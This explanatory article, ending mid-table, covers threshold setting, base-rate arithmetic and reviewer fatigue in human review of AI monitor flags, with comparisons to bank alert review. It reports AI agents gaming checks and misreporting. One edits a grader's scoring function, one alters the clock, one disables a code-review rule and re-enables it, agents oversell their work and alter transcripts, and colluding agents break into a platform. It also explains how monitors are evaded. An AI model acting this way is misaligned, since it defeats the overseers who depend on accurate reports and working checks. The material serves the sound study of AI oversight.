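# Threshold setting and alert fatigue in human review of AI monitor flags

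## What happens between a monitor's flag and a human decision?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files or sending data over a network. A coding agent does this to write and maintain software. Agents sometimes take actions that nobody wanted, such as deleting a colleague's work or uploading a password, so companies run a second automated system, called a monitor, that scores an agent's actions or written reasoning for signs of danger. The monitor raises a flag when a score passes a set level, called the threshold, and some of these flags go to a person.

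Threshold setting is the choice of how suspicious an action must look before a monitor flags it for human review. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also flags more harmless ones, so reviewers have more to read. The choice is harder because reviewers probably read the thousandth flag of the day less carefully than the tenth. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention and response that comes with many alerts, most of them false, was a known problem in hospitals and security teams well before people began monitoring AI agents.

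### Before the action or after it

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adapted the following case from its incident log. A user tells a coding agent to clean up old branches, probably meaning stale lines of work on the user's own machine. The agent instead lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern that matches a batch of them, and issues a delete command.

One way to catch this is to check the command before it runs. In the simplest version, the agent pauses and the user approves or denies the command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked that way by default for most subscribers until August 2026, when an automated check replaced the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes how the check works. Operations that change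 nothing, such as reading a file, run without going to the classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later through version control. Deleting branches on a server fits neither exemption, so the classifier reviews that command. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could sway the verdict. A quick first pass returns only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it blocks, a slower second pass reasons through the case and may reverse the result.

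When the block stands, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, and if nobody is at the screen, the program ends. Most flags in this design therefore need no human attention, and a false one makes the agent try again. Anthropic chose a harsher response for tests in which a model might break out of its test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier in those tests blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

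A reviewer can also catch the deletion afterward. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes how AI companies do this for the agents they use internally. A monitor checks the transcript, the record of what the agent did, and flags suspicious activity. A human reviewer then judges whether the activity is concerning and chooses a response. The branches are gone by then, but the reviewer can still have them restored from a copy or stop the agent before it does the same elsewhere. Unlike with approval, no one is waiting, so both the monitor and the reviewer can take longer.

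Few flags reach a human reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) compiles figures Anthropic published about its internal agents. Monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and after automated filtering, people read about 50 of them, or about one in 2,000, with AI-written summaries. OpenAI also places layers of automated review ahead of its human reviewers.

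Suppose the branch deletion is among the fifty. The reviewer wants to know what the user meant, who else was using those branches and whether the agent had any sign that they were shared. If the user wanted the branches deleted, the reviewer closes the case. If their ownership is unclear, the reviewer escalates, passing the flag to someone who can look more carefully, perhaps the engineer who runs the server. If the agent is still working through its list, it makes sense to stop it before investigating.

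Security operations centers, the teams that watch a company's networks for intruders, divide their work among tiers of analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a first tier that sorts incoming alerts, a second that investigates incidents, and a third that hunts for threats that raised no alert. Its formal account of the work also includes the case where nobody ever makes a decision on an alert.

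A decision to stop the agent also needs a mechanism to enforce it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, where the rejection changes what the system can do next. A company with reviewers, a queue and a log of rejections can still have only advisory review.

### Counting true and false flags

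Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 100 of them are dangerous. The base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous, is then 0.01%. Suppose also that the monitor has a loose threshold and flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones. The day's actions fall into four groups.

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true flags) | 9,999 (false flags) |
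| Not flagged | 10 (misses) | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The columns show how the monitor performs. Its detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that it flags, 90 out of 100. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. The top row shows the flags that the reviewer receives. Precision is the share of those flags that point to a dangerous action, 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. The false alert share is the remaining 99.1%.

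Banks are a useful comparison because for decades they have used software to score transactions and staff to read the alerts, with crime making up a tiny part of the traffic. They have also had to account to regulators for what their staff do with those alerts, so they have a longer record to learn from than AI companies do. However, when a bank reports its "false positive rate", it usually means the false alert share. The monitor in the table therefore has a false positive rate of 1% as computer scientists define the term, but 99% as banks usually use it.

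Now raise the threshold, so that the monitor flags only 70% of the dangerous actions but just 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| True flags a day | 90 | 70 |
| False flags a day | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 10 | 30 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6.5% |

The strict threshold has seven times the precision of the loose one, but the monitor misses three times as many dangerous actions. Returning to the loose threshold would catch 20 more of them and add about 9,000 false flags, or 450 for each extra catch. Assuming, only for scale, that a flag takes five minutes to read, the strict queue would occupy about 11 people for an eight-hour day and the loose one about 105.

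All of these rates depend on a judgment about which actions are dangerous, and people differ about that. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers were simulated and the set leaned toward hard cases, so this number should not be used as an estimate for human staff. Still, a gap as large as the one between 45 and 87 would change the base rate, and every figure that depends on it, even if the threshold stayed the same.

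### Why rare danger makes for false flags

Even at the strict threshold, where the monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in a thousand, it produces fourteen false flags for every true one. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why this happens in the detection of break-ins to computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. The paper's first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the 99% of sick people who do.

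The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write b for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate:

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

When the base rate b is tiny, 1 − b is nearly 1, so the false positive rate F must also be tiny or false alarms will outnumber real ones. Axelsson imagined a small site that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, which makes a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches everything, its false positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting detection to 70% lowers precision only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited far more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize an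 intrusion.

The same holds for the million actions. For half of the flags to be real at 70% detection, the monitor could raise only 70 false flags a day. That is a false positive rate of 0.007%, about one-fourteenth of the rate at the strict threshold.

Axelsson said his intrusion rates were guesses, but later measurements have been no more encouraging. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, a far lower precision than that of the loose threshold here.

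A monitor can also look more accurate than it is when harmful actions are rare. A system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of the million actions. An unflagged action is almost certainly harmless under either threshold, since about 1 in 99,000 unflagged actions is harmful under the loose threshold and 1 in 33,000 under the strict one. Both rates look low, although the monitor misses three times as many harmful actions under the strict threshold.

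Test sets can mislead in a similar way. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 test actions as dangerous, so a monitor that flagged all 125 would have a precision of 66%. If the same monitor flagged all of the million actions, its precision would be 0.01%. Detection and false positive rates can carry over from a test to real use if the actions are of a similar kind, but precision can carry over only if the base rate does too.

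### Sensitivity and criterion

The loose and strict thresholds are two of many possible settings. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It runs from the point where the monitor flags nothing and both rates are zero to the point where it flags everything and both are 100%. A monitor that flagged at random would trace a straight diagonal between these points. A useful monitor's curve bows above the diagonal, and the better the monitor, the closer its curve comes to full detection with no false positives. Lowering the threshold moves the monitor along its curve, raising both the detection rate and the false positive rate.

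With some monitors, catching more dangerous actions means sending many more harmless ones to a person. Turan's monitor gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It sent 26% of the harmless actions to a person with the threshold at 35, and 88% with the threshold at 10. Catching every dangerous action meant sending nearly everything. Many of the commands had been chosen or disguised to be difficult to judge, and ordinary traffic is easier.

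Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later used to study perception, separates two things that a point on the curve combines, sensitivity and the criterion. In this model, every action yields some amount of evidence of danger. The amounts for harmless and dangerous actions form two overlapping bell curves, with the peak for dangerous actions at a higher value. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and it measures how well the observer can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The criterion, which for a monitor is the threshold, is the amount of evidence at which the observer starts to call an action dangerous.

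Both quantities follow from the two rates. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. Then:

d′ = z(D) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(D) + z(F)]

The criterion c is zero when the threshold lies midway between the peaks, and positive when the observer leans toward letting things pass. In the example, the monitor has the same ability at both thresholds, a d′ of 3.6, but c is 0.5 at the loose threshold and 1.3 at the strict one.

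A better monitor would have a larger d′. If d′ rose to 4.5 and the false positive rate stayed at 0.1%, detection would rise from 70% to 92%, but precision would rise only to 8.4%, which is consistent with Axelsson's argument.

This distinction can be applied to Claude Code's classifier, whose quick first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a second, reasoning pass added, Anthropic reports 0.4% wrongly blocked and 17% missed. From these rates, d′ works out at 2.9 for the first pass and 3.6 for the two together, which suggests that the second pass improved discrimination as well as making the system more lenient. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

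Sensitivity also depends on what counts as danger. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse by users and give each a priority for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both figures use the classifier's flags as the reference, so they don't account for harms that both systems missed.

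Like a monitor, a human reviewer has a sensitivity and a criterion. A tired reviewer may lose the ability to tell dangerous commands from routine ones (lower sensitivity), or may still see the difference but need much more evidence before blocking a command (a higher criterion). These problems have different remedies, and the detection rate alone can't distinguish them. This limits what we can conclude from an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers approved a coding agent's commands one by one until the experimenters swapped in a clearly dangerous one. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after fifty or more prompts. Without knowing how often the same testers refused harmless commands, we can't tell whether their sensitivity fell or their criterion rose.

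The detection rate that matters is the monitor's multiplied by the reviewer's. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. In the million-action example, suppose that reviewers with the strict queue read every flag and recognize 80% of the 70 real dangers, catching 56. The loose queue contains 90 real dangers, so its reviewers catch more only if they recognize over 62% of them while reading nearly ten times as many flags.

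## How often are AI monitors wrong about what agents do?

Researchers usually measure a monitor's errors by having it read transcripts that people have already judged. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, did this with five AI models and two kinds of misbehavior, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, for example to hide a dangerous skill. In one reward hacking transcript, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system that solves programming contest problems. It found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and edited the scoring function to pass every submission.

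At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, that 71 to 81% of the sandbagging was caught, and that there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At a 5% false positive rate, that ratio would arise if roughly 3 to 5% of the transcripts contained misbehavior.

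The transcripts came from tests of 21 models on software and research tasks by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. To find reward hacking, METR checked runs with odd scores and searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and people then reviewed each candidate. This produced 103 natural examples to compare with 1,014 runs that reviewers had confirmed as benign. METR found no severe sandbagging in its records, so it told a model to sabotage tasks and had another model edit the instruction out of the reasoning. The 80% therefore describes staged sandbagging, which METR says is often obvious. The natural reward hacks may also be easier to detect than average, since a keyword search finds agents that wrote about what they were doing.

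METR's own best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at the same 5% false positive rate. Hall and Thompson's result for reward hacking is a good deal higher, although they reused METR's prompt and some of its models. Some of the gap may be noise, because there were about a hundred examples and METR calls its own estimates noisy.

Monitors missed some obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and praised its valid optimizations. METR also found that monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If nearly every score is 0 or 10, moving the threshold changes few verdicts.

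METR used a false positive rate of 5% because that produced about as many false flags as its researchers had time to check in a round of testing. In the million-action example, the same rate would produce about 50,000 false flags a day, fifty times as many as the strict threshold.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Monitors differ in how they balance missed misbehavior against false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on the same 3,010 samples. Each request came with one benign response and one containing misbehavior, so a monitor could not succeed just by learning which requests looked risky.

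The source of the labels varied with the kind of misbehavior. For harmful requests, the researchers reused people's earlier choices between two responses, and for insecure code, they used existing pairs of safe and unsafe programs. For sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a suggestion it should reject, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly until a hint pointed to a wrong answer. For specification gaming, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task, two experts had to agree on the label. The researchers dropped ambiguous cases, so the labels are more clear-cut than those a reviewer would have to assign in practice.

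Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The correlation is only moderate, which suggests that the models differ both in how readily they raise a flag, which trades one kind of error for the other, and in sensitivity, which reduces both. On the line that the researchers fitted through the results, a monitor that misses 30% of the misbehavior also flags about 36% of the benign samples. These were mostly cheap models, several of them now well behind the best available, so the error rates are probably out of date, though the trade-off may still hold.

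Changing the prompt could also reduce one type of error while increasing the other. When the researchers required a monitor to quote evidence, it missed fewer violations of safety rules and permissions, but false alarms rose sharply. They suggest that this requirement leads a monitor to over-interpret text that is easy to quote. Requiring quotes helped little with sycophancy, where there is often no single incriminating line.

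Training helped mainly with the kind of misbehavior in the training data. After the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. A company that tested this monitor only on insecure code would have thought it almost perfect. Training on the full set of 153,581 examples, which included no specification gaming, still left the miss rate on specification gaming at 70%.

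### Cheating or honest failure?

Agents fail at tasks far more often than they cheat, and the result can look the same. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test around this problem. An agent must match orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without doing the work. It can also make an honest mistake, such as entering the wrong quantity, and then mark the order complete. In each case, the score overstates the agent's real progress.

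A program labeled the runs, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. It replayed each run, checked whether the agent had used either cheat, and undid the cheat in the final state to see whether the score fell. This establishes what the agent did, but not whether it meant to cheat or was confused.

A small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 60 runs, including 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. The table shows the results for two AI monitors and a simple program that looked only for the two known cheats.

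| Monitor | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

With rewritten prompts, the small monitor either flagged more than half of the honest failures or missed most of the cheating. The stronger Gemini model did better on identical inputs, and with other prompts and evidence it never flagged more than 3 honest failures. Fourteen attempts are too few to say how much better it was. The two rules did best, but they can only find the cheats they were written to detect.

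A third cheat, which neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned, was to add orders that nobody asked for and finish them. An agent that has finished two of its four required orders has a score of 50%, and adding and finishing two extra orders raises it to 67%. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but flagged none of 25 such runs, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. The small Llama monitor, given the full log, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar. But every explanation it gave wrongly described the agent as having removed required orders. A reviewer who checked would find all the required orders in place and might reasonably dismiss a correct flag.

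In a larger set of 288 runs, another small agent attempted the known cheats only four times. With the first prompt, the Llama monitor flagged 77 of 162 honest failures (48%) and 39 of 113 honest successes (35%). That made 116 false alarms, compared with at most four correct catches. The high rate among successes suggests that something in ordinary work, rather than inflated scores, triggered the flags.

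### How common is misbehavior in real use?

None of these test sets can give a base rate, because the researchers chose or produced the bad cases. Transluce, which makes tools for studying the behavior of AI agents, looked for one in about 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from Transluce's own staff. Transluce measured overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check or review without permission.

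| | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's own, all cases | Transluce's own, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one severe case, the agent turned off the rule that a person must approve changes, merged its code into the shared version, and turned the rule back on. The rate of about 2% for each behavior applies only to the public sessions, where one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases (41). Without those cases, the evasion rate would be nearer 1%. That user's sessions had explicit rules about code review, so there were more rules the agent could break.

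The labels came from an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, using detailed written criteria. Transluce's staff refined the criteria by checking samples by hand, and a second model generated arguments against each finding of severity. Any false positives from the judge would inflate the measured base rate. If it wrongly marked 1% of harmless public sessions as severe, about half of the 1.9% would be false positives. The results from Transluce's own sessions make such a large error less likely, because the judge marked at most one of those 3,671 sessions as severe evasion, and that count includes any false positives. Missed severe cases are harder to rule out, because the criteria treated unclear cases as not severe and Transluce found that lies by omission were hard to spot.

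These rates are per session, whereas the million-action example used a rate per action. If each session contains 200 actions and each bad session contains one bad action, then 2% of sessions being bad means 0.01% of actions are bad, which is the base rate in that example. A team that scores whole sessions will therefore see a much higher base rate than one that scores each action, even if the agents behave identically.

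### The same monitor at a lower base rate

A test set with a high share of bad cases, like Turan's, makes precision look better than it will be in use. The best result METR reported for reward hacking was a detection rate of 87% with a false positive rate of 5%. The table applies those rates to 10,000 runs and changes only the share that are bad.

| Share of runs that are bad | True flags | False flags | Precision |
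|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,350 | 250 | 95% |
| 9.2% | 802 | 454 | 64% |
| 2% | 174 | 490 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The 50% misbehavior rate comes from AutoMonitor-Bench, and the 9.2% rate is the share of reward hacks when METR's 103 examples are combined with its 1,014 benign runs. METR warns against using its label counts to measure how common the behavior is. The last two rows use the rate of severe misbehavior in the public sessions and the rate of severe overselling in Transluce's own sessions. With the same monitor, nearly every flag would be real at the rate in the first row, compared with about one in fifty at the rate in the last row.

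The calculation assumes that the monitor's detection and false positive rates are the same on real work as in tests, but they may not be. Reward hacking in a test is a different behavior from evading a code review. Real sessions also contain many honest failures, and Kezendirane found that a weak monitor often flags these.

For half of the flags to be real, the monitor's false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8% at a 2% base rate, or about 0.09% at a 0.1% base rate. Measuring a rate as low as 0.09% requires a lot of benign transcripts. A monitor with that rate would wrongly flag about one of METR's 1,014 reviewed runs, which is too few to distinguish it from a monitor with two or three times as many errors. METR has another 8,229 runs that it presumes are benign, but it estimates that 6% of them are mislabelled. A perfect monitor would flag the mislabelled runs and so appear to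 have a false positive rate of 6%.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested aren't workable where a team must catch nearly every case, but could be very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The estimate needs a correction. At a 2% base rate, the monitor in the table would flag 6.6% of all runs, more than three times the true rate. If D is the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then:

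base rate = (share flagged − F) / (D − F)

This gives the correct 2% only if the team knows F accurately. If the team believed F was 5% when it was really 6%, the team would estimate a base rate of 3.2%. So even for this purpose, someone has to review enough ordinary transcripts to measure the false positive rate.

### How much there is to read

That review can be very slow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared board. The news outlet Semafor compared the text of the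 transcripts to about 10,000 typical novels, which would take one person working full time about 40 years to read at eight hours a novel.

The investigators had AI models do most of the reading and used roughly $400,000 in API credits to run them. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the money went to other analyses and experiments. Few monitor flags will need this kind of investigation, but the five minutes per flag assumed earlier is plausible only if the reviewer is checking a short action or reading a good summary. When a transcript is as long as several novels, a human reviewer is mostly judging what another model has written about it.

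Long transcripts also make monitors less reliable. Kezendirane cites work by Martin and Roger, who found that leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity. Most samples in AutoMonitor-Bench are no longer than several thousand tokens, while Hall and Thompson say the Hugging Face transcripts often ran to millions. Error rates measured on short samples therefore probably understate how often monitors are wrong in long sessions.

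A monitor could also read a transcript correctly and still be wrong about what the agent did, because the transcript itself can be false. METR found that agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that a command shown was not the one the agent ran.

METR called its own analysis agents "often-unreliable", partly because they sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Semafor describes a case in which an analysis agent failed to identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious. A second AI analyst then checked the work and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. If two models tend to make the same mistakes, using one to check the other catches fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent.

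## What do banks' money laundering and fraud alerts turn out to be?

To learn how often a monitor is wrong, a team has to check its flags against what actually happened. Banks record what their staff decide about alerts. These records show fairly well which card fraud alerts were right, but for money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate money), they mostly show what the staff believed.

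### From a transaction to a police inquiry

Laws in most countries require banks to look for money laundering and report it. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) describes how they do it, drawing on 63 interviews with people in banking, technology, regulation and law enforcement. A bank typically loads its completed transactions into monitoring software in daily, weekly or monthly batches. Most of this software applies rules that look for patterns such as a burst of payments adding up to a round figure or unexpected activity in a dormant account. Many rules ignore transactions below a certain amount, which the bank can vary by customer group. Some software also compares a customer's behavior with what the bank knows about them or with the behavior of similar customers. The money has usually moved before anyone sees the alert, so reviewing alerts resembles reviewing an agent's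 transcript after the fact.

In the largest banks, alerts pass through up to three levels of staff. The first level closes obvious false alarms. The second looks for grounds for concern, and the third, which has the most experienced investigators and the best access to outside data, recommends whether to tell the authorities. Staff at any level can close an alert. In the United States, banks send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that gives police and other agencies access to them. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, review teams in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to identify reports worth acting on and assign them to an agency.

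Redhead estimates that 70 to 95% of alerts are false positives, 2 to 10% lead to a report, and less than 10% of the reports are of immediate use to the police. The largest count comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study in which the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, surveyed 19 of its members. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked police inquiries, a median of 4% of SARs led to one. At those rates, 10,000 alerts would produce about 400 SARs and 16 inquiries.

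Both steps in that calculation are rough. The ratio of SARs to alerts isn't quite the share of alerts that led to a SAR, because one SAR can cover several alerts about the same customer, and a SAR can begin with a tip from an employee rather than an alert. The share of SARs that prompted an inquiry misses some uses, because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank.

The banks employed more than 14,000 people on this kind of compliance, so there were about five alerts per person per working day. Even if only a quarter of them read alerts, each would have had over twenty minutes per alert, compared with the five minutes per flag assumed earlier for AI monitors.

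Alerts from people end in a report more often than alerts from software. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of alerts raised by staff who deal with customers lead to one. These employees can often find an innocent explanation before raising an alert. Some of the difference may also come from reviewers giving more weight to a colleague's suspicion than to a rule.

### How useful are the reports?

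Estimates of how many reports the police use are less reliable than counts of alerts, because agencies rarely trace what happens to a report. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, which put the share of reports with immediate investigative value at 10%. Authorities kept most of the rest for possible later use. Former senior law enforcement officials interviewed for a 2019 study guessed that the share was 1 to 2%.

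Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to the newest official figures, in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). This total includes reports from casinos, money transfer companies and others. Banks and similar institutions filed 2.6 million of the 4.7 million SARs in fiscal 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

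FinCEN also lists how investigators used the reports, but most of these statistics describe investigations rather than individual reports. Of the cases that the IRS's criminal investigators opened, 88.6% had at least one report about the main subject, counting both SARs and routine reports of large cash transactions. Only about one case in ten began with a SAR. Neither figure gives the share of SARs that were useful, because almost all SARs could go unread even if every case involved one.

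People under investigation in five FBI programs, covering crimes such as complex fraud and terrorism, appeared in about 20,000 SARs during the year, or 0.4% of those filed. Some of these SARs may be counted twice. The share for all agencies must be higher, because many others use the database, but nobody outside the government can say by how much. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting system, argues that FinCEN is breaking the law by not publishing the data needed to evaluate the system.

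Counting SARs one at a time may also understate their value. In 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for a FinCEN award, investigators reviewed 16,172 reports, or more than 400 per case. Many of those reports would probably have looked useless on their own. But agencies chose these cases as their best, so the cases are weak evidence about ordinary reports.

### Where does "95% false positives" come from?

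People who sell or advise on monitoring software often say that about 95% of money laundering alerts are false positives. *Silencing the Noise*, a brochure from the vendor NICE Actimize, attributes "up to 95%" to unnamed studies. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on another vendor's site, gives 90 to 95% and credits the accounting firm PwC. The source may be a September 2010 PwC paper on tuning these systems, which Redhead also used. A later PwC document puts the average at 90 to 99%. None of these passages mentions a sample or defines a false positive, so it's unclear how anyone arrived at the figure.

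The best-documented numbers come from EY (2018), another accounting firm, which interviewed banks in late 2017 about what happened to their alerts, mostly in their European operations.

| What happened to the alert | Retail | Corporate | Wealth | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed at the first review | 75.7% | 69.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Raised because of a data error | 1.1% | 15.0% | 0.3% | 9.0% |
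| Investigated but not reported | 9.1% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| Led to a SAR | 14.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Retail banks' false positive rate was 76% if only alerts closed at the first review count as false positives, and 86% if every alert that didn't lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR) counts. By the second measure, the rate was 99.8% in markets divisions, which trade securities. EY found that these divisions often went a whole year without a monitoring alert that led to a SAR. The survey seems to have had about 19 respondents, since most of its percentages are multiples of one nineteenth, and some of these rates may be averages of only three respondents.

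If every alert that doesn't become a suspicious activity report (SAR) counts as a false positive, the 19 American banks had a false positive rate of about 96%, so 95% is a believable estimate for large US banks. Redhead defines a false positive more narrowly, as an alert that investigators judge neither unusual nor suspicious. Under that definition, an alert about an odd payment is not a false positive if it leads the bank to update its file on the customer but not to file a SAR.

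In a later statement, the Bank Policy Institute also left out the qualifications on the 4% follow-up figure. It wrote that about 4% of the 640,000 SARs led to any follow-up, but the original figure was a median and covered only the banks that recorded inquiries.

### What does a closed alert prove?

However a bank defines a false positive, it relies on a reviewer's verdict. A reviewer closes an alert when the evidence doesn't seem suspicious enough, which doesn't prove that the customer is innocent. Each bank sees only its own part of a customer's dealings, so a scheme spread over five banks may look ordinary at each of them. Nobody is likely to correct a wrong verdict either, because launderers don't identify themselves, as one specialist told Redhead.

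Suppose the software at two banks raises the same 10,000 alerts, and 1,000 of them involve real laundering. Staff at the first bank report 300 of the real cases and 100 innocent customers, and the bank records the other 9,600 alerts as false positives, a rate of 96%. Staff at the second bank are more worried about being blamed for missing a case, so they report 500 real cases and 1,000 innocent customers, and the recorded rate is 85%. At both banks, 90% of the alerts are actually false. If the reviewers at either bank closed every alert unread, the software would look useless, because the recorded rate would rise to 100%.

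A SAR records a suspicion, and the Bank Policy Institute stresses that it is not a legal judgment that a crime took place. Banks differ in how much suspicion they require. Some want clear proof of a crime, while others report any pattern consistent with one. Banks also sometimes file defensively, to avoid blame or a fine. The police may ignore a SAR because they lack staff or have other priorities, so their inaction doesn't mean that the customer was innocent.

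Convictions are the closest thing to proof, but there are few of them. The FBI counted 2,795 people under investigation who were convicted in fiscal 2025 and had links to SARs or cash reports. The police chose to pursue these people, often for reasons unrelated to the report. Banks know even less about the launderers whose transactions never raised an alert. They can't calculate a detection rate because nobody knows how much laundering there is.

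### Card fraud has a victim who complains

When a thief uses a stolen card, the cardholder usually sees the charge and disputes it. The cardholder gets the money back, and the merchant loses the goods and pays a fee. The merchant can then look up who approved the payment and on what evidence, and count the mistakes. These records have a gap too, since a declined payment leaves no charge to dispute. An honest customer whose card was refused may complain or may just use another card.

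Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud detection company, tested how well professionals review alerts, using transactions with known outcomes. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three experienced fraud analysts real payments to an online retailer. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and payments they hadn't seen.

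In normal use, the retailer's software gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. It approves payments below 500, which are 82% of the total, and rejects those above 617, which are 3%. Analysts mostly review the payments in between. The experiments used only these payments, so they measured how well people do on cases that are hard for the software.

The analysts sometimes saw only the payment details, such as the addresses and the card's history, and sometimes also saw the software's score.

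| | 2021, details only | 2021, with score | 2022, details only | 2022, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments reviewed | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
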